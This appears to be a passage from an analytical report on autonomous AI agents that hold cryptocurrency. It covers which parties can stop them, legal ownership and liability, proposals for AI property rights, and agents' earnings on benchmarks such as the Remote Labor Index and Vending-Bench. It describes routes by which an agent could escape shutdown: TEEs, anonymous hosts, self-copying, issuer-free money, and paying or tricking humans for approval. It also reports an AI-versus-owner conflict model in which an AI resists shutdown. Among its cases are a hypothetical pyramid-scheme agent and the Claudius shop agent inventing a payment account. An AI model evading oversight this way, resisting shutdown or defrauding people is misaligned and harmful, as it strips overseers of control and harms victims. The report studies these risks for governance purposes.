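| Party | Can they stop the agent? | Can they change what it does? | Can they take its money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever can update the code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new code can use the old key |
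| The model's supplier | Yes, until the agent finds another model | Yes, by altering the model's answers | Possibly, if the model chooses who gets paid |
| The machine's host | Yes, until the agent restarts elsewhere | Not if the TEE works | Not if the TEE works |
| The chip maker | Not directly, but it can stop vouching for the chip | Only if it built in a weakness or kept a secret key | Only if it built in a weakness or kept a secret key |
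| The stablecoin issuer | Only by cutting off money the agent needs | No | It can freeze its own coins and may be able to confiscate them |

Anyone who can update the code has the most power, because they can add an instruction to pay themselves. One developer in the interview study offers three ways to approve updates: a single key, several people signing together, or a DAO vote. With a single key, whoever holds it effectively owns the wallet. Outsiders could see that the code's hash had changed, but perhaps only after the money was gone.

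A developer can also give up the right to make updates. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent on the Solana blockchain whose on-chain programs became permanently unchangeable on 2 August 2026. The agent still needs four things to continue: a working blockchain, money in its wallet, a computer that generates proofs of its actions, and a signed report on its environment for every cycle. The operator controls the last two and also funds the account that pays the transaction fees, so it can still stop the agent by doing nothing.

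The model's supplier has a less obvious kind of control. If an agent signs whatever payment an outside model recommends, the supplier could steer the money without learning the key. The supplier could also close the agent's account. An agent can avoid this dependence by running an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, inside its own TEE. Nvidia has offered TEEs on its AI chips since June 2024. According to Allen and colleagues, the protection slows a small model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 percent, and a 70-billion-parameter model hardly at all. The agent would have to pay for the chips and could use only models whose developers had released the weights.

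The host can turn the machine off. Even companies built around cryptocurrency depend heavily on ordinary hosts. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, Coinbase, Robinhood and several other platforms went down within minutes, while the blockchains kept running. An agent could instead rent computers from many small operators through a decentralized network, but these networks may be smaller than they look. Wu notes that one of them, io.net, lists 327,000 registered devices, of which only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day.

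Changing hosts is also difficult for an agent whose key exists only inside one processor. It needs a way to pass the key to a TEE on another machine, and any system that approves the transfer becomes another point of control.

Anyone relying on a TEE must trust the chip maker to have built the processor as promised and not to have kept a copy of its secret keys. Researchers have repeatedly published weaknesses in TEEs. Engineers designed them mainly to resist hostile software, and newer server versions give up some protection against physical attacks in return for speed. That compromise may suit a bank renting machines from a large cloud company with a reputation to protect, but it suits an ownerless agent less well, because the agent's host may be an anonymous stranger who could extract the key and empty the wallet. The host's incentive to do so would grow with the balance. A thief with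 the key could also sign transactions exactly as the agent does, so outsiders might not notice that someone else had gained control of the wallet.

The last party is the issuer of the agent's money. Agents mostly pay each other in stablecoins, tokens whose value follows a currency such as the dollar, because they need predictable prices. The leading coin for this purpose is USDC, issued by Circle. Circle and Tether, which issues the rival coin USDT, can freeze their coins in any wallet and already do so at the request of sanctions authorities. They don't need the private key, because each issuer's own smart contract blocks transfers of the frozen coins. A court might also order a freeze, although this raises separate questions about who has title to the money.

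If an agent has $80,000 in USDC and $20,000 in ether, Circle can freeze the USDC but not the ether, and $20,000 might pay for servers for a long time. The agent could also keep its savings in a currency without an issuer and buy stablecoins only when it needs to pay someone. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that favors bitcoin, found some sign of this preference when it gave 36 language models a total of 9,000 hypothetical decisions about money. Wu reports that the models chose stablecoins for 53 percent of payments but bitcoin for 79 percent of long-term savings. These hypothetical choices may not predict what an agent does with a real balance, but a developer could easily write the strategy into the agent's code.

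### The harms that Marino and Juels expect

An agent can do damage even when people still have some control over it. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2026) argue that cryptocurrency lets agents cause kinds of harm that a bank account would not. A bank can identify its customer, block a suspicious payment and often reverse a mistaken one. On a blockchain, no central authority can block a transfer, completed transactions are final, and wallets have no names attached. A smart contract can also pay a stranger automatically, so the two sides don't need to trust each other.

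The paper derives three dangers from these properties. "Autonomy" means nobody may be able to prevent or undo what an agent does with its money. "Anonymity" means investigators may not be able to trace a harmful transaction to an agent, or even tell that an AI was responsible. "Automaticity" means an agent can recruit helpers and suppliers more easily, because a smart contract guarantees their payment.

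Their main example is an agent instructed to increase its cryptocurrency holdings, which it does by creating a pyramid scheme. The scheme runs as a smart contract, so it continues to attract victims even if somebody finds the agent and shuts it down. The agent could use the proceeds to offer a reward for a crime in the physical world, and the contract could pay the criminal long after the agent was gone.

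Human criminals can already do all of this. Marino and Juels rely mostly on hypothetical cases and the record of human crime, so they don't establish how much worse agents would make the problem. But the example does show a weakness in any plan that focuses only on stopping agents, because unplugging an agent doesn't affect the contracts it has already deployed.

The paper understates what people can do about the money. It says that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen", but one of its proposals depends on stablecoin issuers freezing funds. It also acknowledges that authorities can often intervene where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, goods or services, and that the Ethereum community has reversed the blockchain's history at least once. Agents could try to avoid these controls by using poorly regulated exchanges, or mixers, which combine many users' funds to hide where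 the money came from.

### Unstoppable agents and circuit breakers

The IC3 review raises the same concern, but the two papers aren't fully independent, because Ari Juels co-edited the review. The review calls AI agents that nobody can shut down "unstoppable autonomous agents." Someone might deploy one deliberately, or an agent built to serve customers might escape and copy itself, although according to the review, current models can't fully replicate themselves onto outside servers.

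The review also rejects the idea that a crypto wallet makes an agent autonomous. It distinguishes the ability to make decisions from the ability to keep running when others want to stop you. Modern agents already have a good deal of decision-making ability, but a wallet doesn't help them keep running, because operators can still shut down their models and servers. The wallet provides automation, meaning that the agent can pay for things without asking a human each time, and an ordinary payment company could offer the same service.

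Allen and colleagues propose two kinds of safeguard to limit the damage from agents that control money. Caps on spending and on the number of transactions would apply from the start. Circuit breakers would suspend an agent's permissions if it began spending unusually fast or departed from its declared behavior, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. They prefer these measures to relying on reputation, because an agent gets a bad reputation only after it has harmed someone, and nobody can reverse its payments.

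A smart contract might hold $100,000 for an agent and release no more than $1,000 a day. An attacker who hijacked the agent could take only $1,000 on the first day, and a circuit breaker might stop the second payment. But a human or code then has to decide when the agent can resume spending. If a human decides, that human regains some control over the money. If code decides, no human regains control, but an attacker could trigger the breaker to disable an agent that hasn't been hijacked.

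A developer who wants an agent to be unstoppable can leave these safeguards out, so they are more useful for protecting depositors and careful builders than for controlling a hostile agent. Marino and Juels suggest one version that the developer couldn't omit. Stablecoin issuers could require evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check on a phone, before releasing an unusual payment. Marino and Juels recognize that an agent might trick someone into giving that approval. It might also be able to pay someone for it.

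The case that agents can already be stopped is strong for a typical agent today, which uses a commercial model, runs on a known company's servers and keeps its money in USDC. The model provider or the server company could halt it within minutes, and the issuer of USDC could disrupt it. The case is weaker for an agent whose developer has tried to replace all three companies with an open-weight model, several anonymous hosts and a currency that nobody issues. TEE_HEE and the Solana agent each removed some forms of human control but left others. Combining all the replacements would be more expensive and give the agent more ways to fail, but nothing in the technology clearly rules it out.

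Stopping such an agent would also require people to find it and act together. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably detect and shut down an agent on infrastructure where no single party can intervene. Anonymity makes this harder, since an issuer can't freeze a wallet until somebody identifies it, and a host may not know what runs inside a TEE on its own machine.

A shutdown could also make the money impossible to recover. If the only copy of the key is inside the machine, destroying the machine destroys the key, and neither the agent, its developer nor its victims could ever retrieve ether or bitcoin from the wallet. Stablecoins would be easier to recover if their issuer could cancel the inaccessible coins and create replacements, but the issuer would first have to know whom to pay.

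## Who legally owns the assets and who pays for harm

Whom to pay depends on who legally owns the assets, and an AI agent can't legally own assets even if it has the only copy of the key to them. *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how the same gap affects victims, since an AI system can enter a transaction but nobody can sue it when the transaction collapses.

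Working through a company partly solves the problem of who owns an agent's assets and who pays for harm. If a zero-member LLC owns the wallet, the LLC has title to the money and a customer can sue it, even though no person owns the LLC. Ownership and liability are harder to settle when an agent has a key but no company.

### Who could claim an agent's money

The deployer usually has the best claim to an agent's assets. The law treats an AI agent as property, and people own what their property produces, as a farmer owns his cow's calf. If somebody put $10,000 into a wallet and their agent turned it into $1 million, a court would probably treat the whole sum as theirs, even if they could no longer open the wallet. A developer who only wrote the software has a weaker claim, because copyright in a program doesn't normally entitle its author to what others earn by using it.

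Deployers can lose title to the assets by abandoning them, which normally takes both an intention to give them up and an act that shows it. Losing a key or ignoring a wallet for ten years isn't abandonment. A signed public statement renouncing the agent and its money would be much better evidence. Sealing the key inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) is ambiguous, because a deployer who gave up control of the money to reassure investors may not have meant to give up ownership.

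If the deployer has abandoned the wallet, the first person to take possession of it can become its owner. A finder of lost property has a weaker claim, which holds against everyone except the true owner. In the English case *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The court applied this rule and made the goldsmith pay the boy.

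Taking possession of cryptocurrency requires getting the key, so noticing an idle wallet isn't enough. Someone who breaks into the agent's hardware to extract the key may be a lawful finder if the deployer abandoned the money and a thief otherwise, and may be unable to tell which. Fagan's rule, which would give an untraceable agent to whoever first takes control of it, would reduce that risk and give hackers a reason to look for such agents.

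Customers can sometimes reclaim what they paid. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, lets programs form contracts for the parties that use them, even if no human reviewed the deal. But if nobody is using the agent, there may be no party on its side and therefore no contract. A customer who paid and received nothing could then ask for restitution. A court can also declare that whoever holds stolen money holds it in trust for the victim, who can claim whatever was bought with it. Customers who received what they paid for have no such claim, so restitution could not be used to recover the profits of an agent that delivers what it sells.

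The state can also claim property that nobody else claims. American unclaimed-property laws require banks, exchanges and other businesses to hand over customers' assets after a period of inactivity, often three to five years, and the state then keeps them for the owner. The state could end up with an agent's balance at an exchange under these laws. No business holds the assets in a private wallet, so the state has nobody to order to hand them over.

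Under the English rule of *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods, the Crown normally receives the property of dissolved companies and of people who die without a will or close relatives. If a British company deployed an agent and later dissolved, the Crown could become the legal owner of the agent's wallet without any official knowing the wallet existed.

### Suing the money

In theory, these rules nearly always give the money an owner, but most of the possible owners would struggle to sue without a defendant. The US government can avoid this problem through civil forfeiture, in which it sues the property instead of the owner. In *United States of America v. Approximately 127,271 Bitcoin*, filed by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, the coins are the defendants. The government must connect the property to a crime, but it doesn't have to convict anyone or know who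 the owner is.

A Virginia case comes close to the problem of an ownerless agent because a program took the money. *United States returns over $680,000 in stolen cryptocurrency using civil asset forfeiture* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2025) describes how an unidentified person tried to exploit a faulty smart contract belonging to the crypto company SafeMoon in March 2023. An automated trading bot detected the pending transaction, got its own trade in first, and sent the profits to an account its operator controlled. SafeMoon lost more than $8.5 million.

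The bot's operator contacted SafeMoon within hours and threatened to keep all the money unless SafeMoon let them keep a share and took back the rest. SafeMoon agreed to let them keep 20 percent. The FBI later seized about half of that share from accounts at OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Investigators never identified the operator or the original exploiter, so the government sued the funds themselves, gave possible claimants a chance to object, and obtained clear title to more than $680,000. The money is going to SafeMoon's bankruptcy trustee.

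The bot had an owner, since somebody negotiated on its behalf and kept part of the profit, but the procedure would have worked the same way without one. Courts are used to cases in which nobody appears. In *USA v. Approx. 10.19321397 Bitcoin* (2022), from the federal court in eastern California, the government published a notice to unknown claimants. The federal court in Washington, D.C., granted a default judgment in *United States of America v. 155 Virtual Currency Assets*, a terrorism-financing case, after no claimant responded. An AI agent couldn't contest a case like this in its own name even if it read the notice, because it has no legal interest in the money.

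Forfeiture has two important limits. It applies only to property connected with a crime, so the government couldn't use it to take the savings of an agent that had always traded honestly. Winning a judgment also doesn't give the government the private key it may need to move the assets. The FBI could seize SafeMoon's money because an exchange held it. If the money had been ether in a wallet that only software could open, the government might have won title and still been unable to move it. With stablecoins, it could ask the issuer to freeze them.

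### When does a deployer have to pay?

A victim who can find the deployer has several ways to hold them responsible. Under agency law, an agent's acts bind its principal if the principal authorized them or led others to believe it had. Only a person can be an agent in this legal sense, so courts tend to treat software as its user's instrument. That makes it harder for a deployer to argue that the program exceeded its authority. Anat Lior, in an article that Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites, draws an analogy with the rule that makes employers liable for their employees.

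Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, usually without proof of carelessness. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit proceed against a chatbot's developers, not the chatbot itself, after a teenager's suicide. But product liability generally covers physical injury and property damage, so it wouldn't help most people who lost money to a dishonest trading agent.

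Negligence is more flexible. The victim has to show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was a foreseeable result. Releasing an agent with no spending limit and no way to stop it could itself be the careless act.

All of these claims become harder to prove as an agent changes. Someone might release an agent in 2026 to sell advertising. By 2031 it could have switched to another company's model, rewritten most of its tools and made 40 copies of itself, one of which starts defrauding pensioners. If the deployer has died, the agent's authority to act for them has normally ended. If the deployer is alive, they can say they never made the product that committed the fraud, since product liability usually depends on whether a product was defective when it left its maker. The model's developer and the server company can both say they supplied something harmless. Qu and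 colleagues expect adaptation and copying to make it increasingly hard to trace harm to a particular person in a way a court would accept.

A negligence claim holds up better after these changes than the other claims, because it can focus on the original release. A deployer who designed an agent to rewrite and copy itself without supervision can hardly call that behavior unforeseeable. The victim must still connect the decision to release the agent to a fraud five years later, when the deadline for suing may have passed and few records may survive. No legal theory will help the victim collect from a deployer who is bankrupt or anonymous.

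Qu and colleagues therefore want the law to attach duties to the agent's assets. They suggest a limited form of legal personality, under which a court could fine an agent, order it to stop an activity, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. Authorities could freeze or seize its funds. People who materially helped deploy the agent or benefited from it would remain liable for what the assets couldn't cover, especially if they had left out safeguards the law required.

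This combination is sensible, because the assets are easier to find than a vanished deployer and the remaining liability discourages people from shifting blame to the agent. But the proposal doesn't specify how much help counts as material. A company that rents a server to an anonymous customer has helped the agent, and so has the developer of an open-weight model that millions of people have downloaded. "Benefit" could also cover a daughter who receives the profits of her late father's trading agent.

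### The case for letting an agent own property

A more ambitious proposal would make the agent the legal owner of its money. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already do. Their proposal is for future systems that can do most human work and pursue their own goals over long periods, and they mainly want to prevent a violent conflict between such systems and humanity.

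One model describes the conflict between an AI and its owner as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Today an AI's owner can legally switch it off, reprogram it or take whatever it earns. A system with goals that its owner dislikes therefore has reason to resist, and the owner has reason to act first. The model's payoffs are illustrative.

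| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein propose small, enforceable deals rather than a promise not to attack, which wouldn't help because there might be no court left to enforce it after a successful attack. For example, an AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing power that it can use as it likes. Each deal gives both sides 3 points and leaves them free to make another. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 points it could have gained from a surprise attack, so peace becomes the better choice.

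The AI needs property rights because otherwise somebody could confiscate what it earned. It needs the right to sue for deliberate harm because otherwise people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein consider political rights such as voting unnecessary. They also reject giving AI systems only a right not to be shut down. Such a right burdens humans and gives them little in return, so an AI would have good reason to expect them to withdraw it.

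The model's result depends on how much each side values future gains. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing future gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But if each side values every deal 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series of deals is worth only 3,000 points, which is less than the gain from attacking. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the two sides would have to make more than about 80 deals a year for peace to be worth more than attacking. An agent that expects its server to shut down next month has much less reason to cooperate than one that expects to trade for decades.

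Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that mutual attack remains possible even when both sides would gain more from trade, because neither wants to be the only one cooperating. They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This evidence is encouraging, but it may not apply to AI agents, which, unlike the people in these studies, could copy themselves and hide all their wealth behind a private key.

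The argument about deterrence is more relevant to an ownerless agent. An AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway has nothing to lose, so further threats do little to deter it. Once it has property and contracts, a court can threaten to take them away.

A self-owning agent already has something to lose, because it controls money even without legal title to it, and a freeze on that money could hurt it today. Legal rights would add a reason to behave well. If the state can take the agent's money as ownerless property whether or not it has done anything wrong, an honest agent has as much reason to hide as a dishonest one. If the law recognized the agent's title, a court could punish fraud and leave lawful earnings alone.

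### Would personhood protect the wrong people?

AI personhood raises the same worry as Delaware's AIC, that a company could collect the benefits of a risky project and leave victims to sue an AI with very little money. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made this objection in 2017, when the European Parliament was considering a status of "electronic person" for robots.

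In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, Brensing (2026) accepts that the danger is real and proposes a structure meant to avoid it. An AI would run an operating company in a country such as Cyprus or Malta. A holding company controlled by a human would own the operating company, could veto its decisions or shut it down, and would bear ultimate liability. The operating company would publish quarterly reports, undergo annual audits, and keep half of its net profit. The other half would fund research and advocacy on AI governance, including possible legal recognition for AI. Brensing says a pilot is under development in Cyprus.

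He argues more from precaution and accountability than from deterrence. He thinks courts already struggle to assign responsibility when nobody could predict a system's decision or reconstruct it afterward, and that an operating company would give victims one clear place to start. But to get money from the human behind the holding company, a victim might still have to persuade a court to disregard the corporate structure, which courts do only in unusual cases.

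Brensing's structure also avoids the objection mainly by keeping a human in charge. It would produce an AI-run company with an owner, so it doesn't show how to prevent abuse when there is no owner. Rhee suggests conditions for limited liability that could apply more widely, including federal registration and minimum capital. Keeping deployers liable, as Qu and colleagues propose, would address the objection more directly, because a company would gain little from hiding behind an AI if a victim could sue both.

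### Can a fine deter a program?

Fines work on people partly because people dislike losing money. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI can respond to penalties without having feelings or being conscious. If it pursues a goal over time and needs money or computing power to achieve it, losing those resources makes success less likely, and a capable planner will take that into account.

That is a good answer for an agent whose goal is steady revenue or long-term survival. It's less convincing for an agent that has nearly finished its task and no longer needs the money. It's also less convincing for one that commits fraud because it has misunderstood its instructions, since a fine can't deter an agent that doesn't realize it is breaking the law.

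Copying is a more serious problem. If each copy is a separate legal person, an agent can put its riskiest business in a copy with $1,000 and keep its savings elsewhere. Companies already use subsidiaries to isolate risk in this way, but an agent could create a new copy in minutes. If all the copies are one person, a single faulty copy could bankrupt thousands of honest ones, including some that have since become very different. *Against Coercion* (2026), which also calls for AI property rights, defers the question of how to count copies.

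Some versions of AI property rights would weaken deterrence. *Against Coercion* would give an AI ownership of its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, and would make these rights as inalienable as a human's right to bodily integrity. A creditor presumably couldn't seize the agent's servers, which might be all it had left. The ordinary property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose don't have this problem, since a court can take a debtor's money to satisfy a judgment.

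*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that giving AI agents rights would not prevent people from turning off a dangerous one, because courts already limit people's rights when they conflict with other people's safety, and the same procedures would permit a shutdown. Without rights, a shutdown would require less legal process, but an advanced AI might also be less willing to cooperate. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) agrees that AI systems have more reason to work within the law when it takes their interests into account. Both arguments depend on somebody being able to carry out a shutdown order. If an agent is spread across anonymous hosts, that might be harder than getting the order.

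### Wealth that nobody inherits

An agent with secure legal title to its assets could keep accumulating money indefinitely, because it doesn't retire or die and no heirs divide its estate. If $5 million grew by 7 percent a year and the agent spent none of it, the balance would reach about $147 million after 50 years. The agent could use that money to buy computing power, influence or weapons.

Salib and Goldstein reply that a rich AI would still have good reason to avoid conflict. In one of their examples, each side has an even chance of winning a war that destroys 20 percent of all resources. Each can expect to get 40 percent of the original resources by fighting, so both would do better by agreeing to split everything equally. They also think people could keep finding work even if AI became better at every task, because an AI would gain by spending its limited time on the most valuable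 tasks and paying humans to do the rest. The law could make an AI's rights conditional on not using its wealth to become more dangerous.

They accept that this argument fails if human work stops being worth paying for, or if AI systems need the energy that keeps people alive. The argument also addresses only whether wealthy AI systems would attack people. Even if AI systems never attacked, people could still own a shrinking share of the world's wealth.

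Denying AI systems legal title wouldn't necessarily stop them from accumulating wealth, because an agent can accumulate cryptocurrency without it. Legal recognition would at least let a government tax an agent's profits and limit what it could own. But recognition would also make it easier for agents to acquire land, company shares and bank accounts, which an agent with only a private key would struggle to get without human help. The case for property rights is therefore strongest if a government would recognize only agents that disclosed their assets and accepted taxes and limits. Idaho, Utah and the other states that have banned AI personhood would have to change their laws to grant recognition on those terms.

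### A $5 million wallet and a missing creator

Suppose an agent has $3 million in USDC and $2 million in ether in a wallet that only it can open. Nobody can trace its creator. A small manufacturer pays it $400,000 in USDC for computer chips that don't exist, and the agent immediately exchanges the payment for ether.

The manufacturer can trace its money into the ether and ask a court to declare that it owns $400,000 worth, but only the agent can move the ether. Circle could freeze the USDC, but the manufacturer can't show that any of its money is there. The manufacturer could instead sue the creator as an unknown person, win by default, and ask the court to treat the whole wallet as the creator's property. A judge might agree, but would have to rule that the creator owns the wallet without knowing who the creator is.

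The government may have a better chance. It could seek forfeiture of the ether as the proceeds of fraud. If the agent had used the rest of the wallet to disguise the money, prosecutors might also be able to pursue the USDC. In *United States of America v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts*, the federal court in Washington ordered the forfeiture of accounts linked to alleged North Korean hacks because they were involved in or traceable to money laundering. If prosecutors succeeded here and Circle cooperated, the manufacturer could ask for compensation from the forfeited funds.

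The wallet now holds $5.4 million. The $5 million that didn't come from the manufacturer probably belongs to the creator, but claiming it would mean admitting to being the person behind the fraud. If the manufacturer were the only victim, an innocent creator might pay $400,000 to recover the rest. A creator who feared prosecution, or hundreds of similar claims, would stay hidden. The agent could then keep trading with whatever money nobody had frozen.

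The proposal from Qu and colleagues would help most if the agent had posted a bond before it started selling. With a $500,000 bond, the manufacturer could collect in full without tracing anything. But an anonymous creator has little reason to post one, so the rule would depend on customers and marketplaces refusing to deal with agents that hadn't posted one.

If the agent could own property, the manufacturer could sue it directly, and a fine might have prevented the fraud. If the agent had a 20 percent chance of getting caught and having to return the $400,000, it would still gain $320,000 on average, so only a fine of more than $1.6 million would make the fraud unprofitable. An agent with $5 million could pay that, but a court couldn't collect it from an agent that had only $50,000, or from one that kept all but $50,000 of its $5 million in wallets nobody had connected to it.

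## Whether an agent can earn more than it costs to run

Unless it started with a large reserve, an agent without an owner would have to earn at least as much as it spends to keep running. An agent with $5 million in its wallet could pay a bill of $800 a month for more than 500 years without earning anything. Most agents would start with far less, and nobody would have to pay their bills when the money ran out.

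### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when, over a chosen period such as a month,

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

Inference means running the model, which suppliers price by the token (a fragment of a word). Tools are outside services such as paid search, and hosting is rented servers and storage. The last term covers computing that the agent wastes on work it has to redo or can't sell.

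If an agent costs $800 a month to run and charges $20 per task, it must sell 40 tasks a month to break even. If customers accept 2.5 percent of its work, it must attempt 1,600 tasks a month, or about 53 a day. If they accept half, it needs 80 attempts a month.

This assumes that the $800 stays the same however much the agent works, but every attempt uses tokens. Let p be the share of attempts that customers pay for, v the price, c the cost of one attempt, and F the monthly costs that don't depend on the workload. The agent breaks even on n attempts a month when

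n × (p × v − c) ≥ F

If an agent succeeds at 2.5 percent of its attempts and earns $20 per success, it brings in an average of 50 cents per attempt. If each attempt costs 60 cents, the agent loses an average of 10 cents per attempt, so making more attempts only makes it run out of money sooner. At a 50 percent success rate, it would bring in an average of $10 per attempt, leaving $9.40 toward its fixed costs.

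An agent can run out of money even if its expected revenue is higher than its costs. For example, an agent might have $1,000 in reserve, costs of $800 a month, and a one-in-three chance each month of winning a $3,000 contract. It would earn $1,000 a month on average, but there is a 44 percent chance that it would win nothing in the first two months and be unable to pay the second month's bill. A small business in that position might borrow from its owner or a bank, but an ownerless agent would have few places to borrow.

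### Freelance work

The *Remote Labor Index*, or RLI (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives the best available estimates of price and success rate for freelance work. It contains 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including animations, product designs, floor plans and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work and it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's.

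When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Anthropic published a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about half that in the same comparison.

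With $20 tasks, an acceptance rate of 41.3 percent would reduce the necessary attempts from 1,600 to 97. The professionals charged much more than that for RLI projects, with a median of $200 and an average of $632.60, but the projects are also expensive to attempt. The testers capped spending on each project at $30 at launch, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The table compares these budgets with the average revenue from one attempt, which is the price multiplied by the success rate.

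| Agent or model | Success rate | Maximum budget per project | Average revenue per attempt at $200 | Average revenue per attempt at $632.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | $30 | $5.00 | $15.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $12.50 | $39.54 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $16.66 | $52.70 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $31.60 | $99.95 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Unknown | $82.60 | $261.26 |

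If every attempt used its whole budget, the first four would lose money on $200 projects. At the average price, only Opus 4.8 would make a profit, of less than $3 an attempt. Fable 5 succeeded nearly twice as often as Opus 4.8 but would lose about $50 an attempt, because its budget was three times as large. Actual spending was presumably lower, since the Center chose limits that most runs would not reach.

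Fable 5.2 may be the first of these models that would let an agent earn more than it costs to run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A project that used 5 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens would therefore cost $60. At $200 a project, the agent would keep $22.60 from an average attempt, and 36 attempts a month would cover $800 in other costs. At the average price, it would need only four. But if each project used twice as many tokens, the agent would lose money on average at $200 a project.

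The average price may make the agents look better than they are, because a few projects cost more than $10,000 and the calculation assumes an agent is as likely to complete those as the cheap ones. That assumption has some support, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took professionals longer. The models it tested sometimes finished hours of human work in minutes but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music.

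### What the freelance scores leave out

No client paid for any of this work. RLI measures the quality of work that an agent might be able to sell, though Qu and colleagues cite it among the evidence that agents can earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. The testers supplied the projects, software, computing budget and judges. They also gave each newer model up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when it needed one.

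An agent working for itself would have to find its own clients. RLI excludes projects that require talking to a client, so its scores don't reflect the time a freelancer spends negotiating, making revisions or chasing payment. Upwork might close the agent's account, and Qu and colleagues expect identity checks, CAPTCHAs and rules against automation to be a major barrier. Even if an agent got past these barriers, failing three jobs in five would soon ruin its ratings.

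An agent could limit the damage by withholding bad work, but current models are poor judges of it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human ratings of older models. The judge then estimated that GPT-5.5 had succeeded on 17.9 percent of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8 percent, while the human figures were 6.25 and 8.33 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A judge that can't operate the design software would miss the flaw, but a client who opened the file could refuse to pay.

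In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that even high scores on RLI would not mean that AI could take over whole digital professions, because its tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. A later test supports their caution. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

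But an agent doesn't have to replace an employee to pay for a server. RLI counts only work that is as good as a professional's, and some customers would accept a worse logo for $30. The early agents succeeded mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that took only those jobs would succeed more often than the benchmark suggests, although anyone else could rent the same model and charge less.

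### Running a shop

Running a business tests whether an agent can manage money over many decisions. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500. Each model had to order stock, set prices and pay a $2 daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, compared with $844 for a human who tried it once.

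The average includes some bad runs. In its shortest run, the same model couldn't stock the machine and searched for a support team that didn't exist. It then announced that the business had closed, and when the daily fees continued, it sent an email headed "EMERGENCY: Unauthorized Fees After Business Termination". If the agent had no owner, nobody would have been there to notice the misunderstanding and restart it.

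Newer models have ended with more money, but the balances aren't directly comparable because Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since revised it. Agentpedia, a website about AI tools, quotes best final balances of $5,787.43 for Opus 4.8 and $5,680.26 for Fable 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 was far better at freelance projects but no better at running this business. According to a correction in the *System Card*, Fable 5 did best at its "high" effort setting, not the maximum. The extra reasoning at the maximum setting would have raised its inference bill without raising its profit.

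*AutoVend* (2026) describes a harder simulation, in which an agent manages a network of machines and pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five AI agents did worse than a simple program that followed fixed inventory rules. That program costs almost nothing to run, so an agent competing with it would have higher costs as well as lower sales. The agent could adopt the same rules and use its language model only for unusual problems.

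In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the refrigerator. In about a month, the shop's net worth fell from around $1,000 to less than $800. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let employees talk it into discounts, and for a while told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

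The two companies gave Claudius newer models, better record-keeping tools and an AI boss for a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. Weeks in which the shop lost money became much rarer. But when the *Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the shop ended with a loss of more than $1,000.

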